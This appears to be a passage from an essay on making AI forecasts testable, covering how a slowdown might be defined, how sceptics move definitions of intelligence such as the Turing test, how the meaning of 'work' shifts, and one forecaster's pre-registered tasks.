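The condition about a deliberate slowdown is reasonable, but it could become an excuse for failed forecasts. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called on companies to slow down. In July and August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident. When it later restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, the computing power used for that class of models fell by 59% in the training it analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. It would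 be hard to call that a slowdown of AI research as a whole. Forecasters could avoid this dispute by defining a slowdown now, for example as a fall of a quarter or more in the leading companies' total research compute for six months.

### When sceptics move the definition

Sceptics of AI can also rest their claims on definitions rather than evidence. For decades, people have stopped calling an ability intelligent once a machine had it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this habit by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Anyone who defines intelligence that way will conclude that AI lacks it no matter what AI can do, so the conclusion is not evidence about AI's abilities.

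The Turing test, a recent case, checks whether a person can tell a machine from a human by exchanging text with it. Many people treated it as the mark of a thinking machine until language models passed a popular version of it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "not much about the world changed" afterwards. That is as awkward for anyone who had expected passing the test to transform the economy as it is for the sceptics who dropped the test once AI had passed it.

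Some critics now say that language models are a dead end and that "real intelligence" will need new designs, a view that The Decoder reports is gaining ground among AI researchers. This claim could be tested if the critics named something that language models will still be unable to do by a certain date. Otherwise, they can call every success imitation. A forecast that something will never happen can be tested even without a date. "A language model will never do a clerk's job unaided for a year" would be refuted as soon as one did, whereas "AI will one day do every job" can't be refuted because there is always another day. Marcus's forecast that the technology behind today's agents would never deliver what companies promised is testable in this way, provided that he and the companies agree on what the promise was.

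The meaning of "work" can change too. Now that AI writes much of the code, a software engineer can say that the real work was always deciding what to build. That may be right, and we can check by looking at pay and employment. If firms keep as many engineers as before at similar salaries, the remaining work is valuable, but if they keep only a tenth, the other nine-tenths have lost their jobs, however we define engineering.

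In care, too, it is by definition that only a person can provide human company, but we need evidence to know how many people would pay for it, and how much. Imas's experiment with art prints is a small start on gathering that evidence.

Anson Ho set a better example for sceptics when he forecast that AI was unlikely to manage three of his own tasks at Epoch AI this year. He chose the tasks before AI could do them, so he can't make the test harder afterwards. If a model completes all three by 31 December, he will have been too pessimistic.
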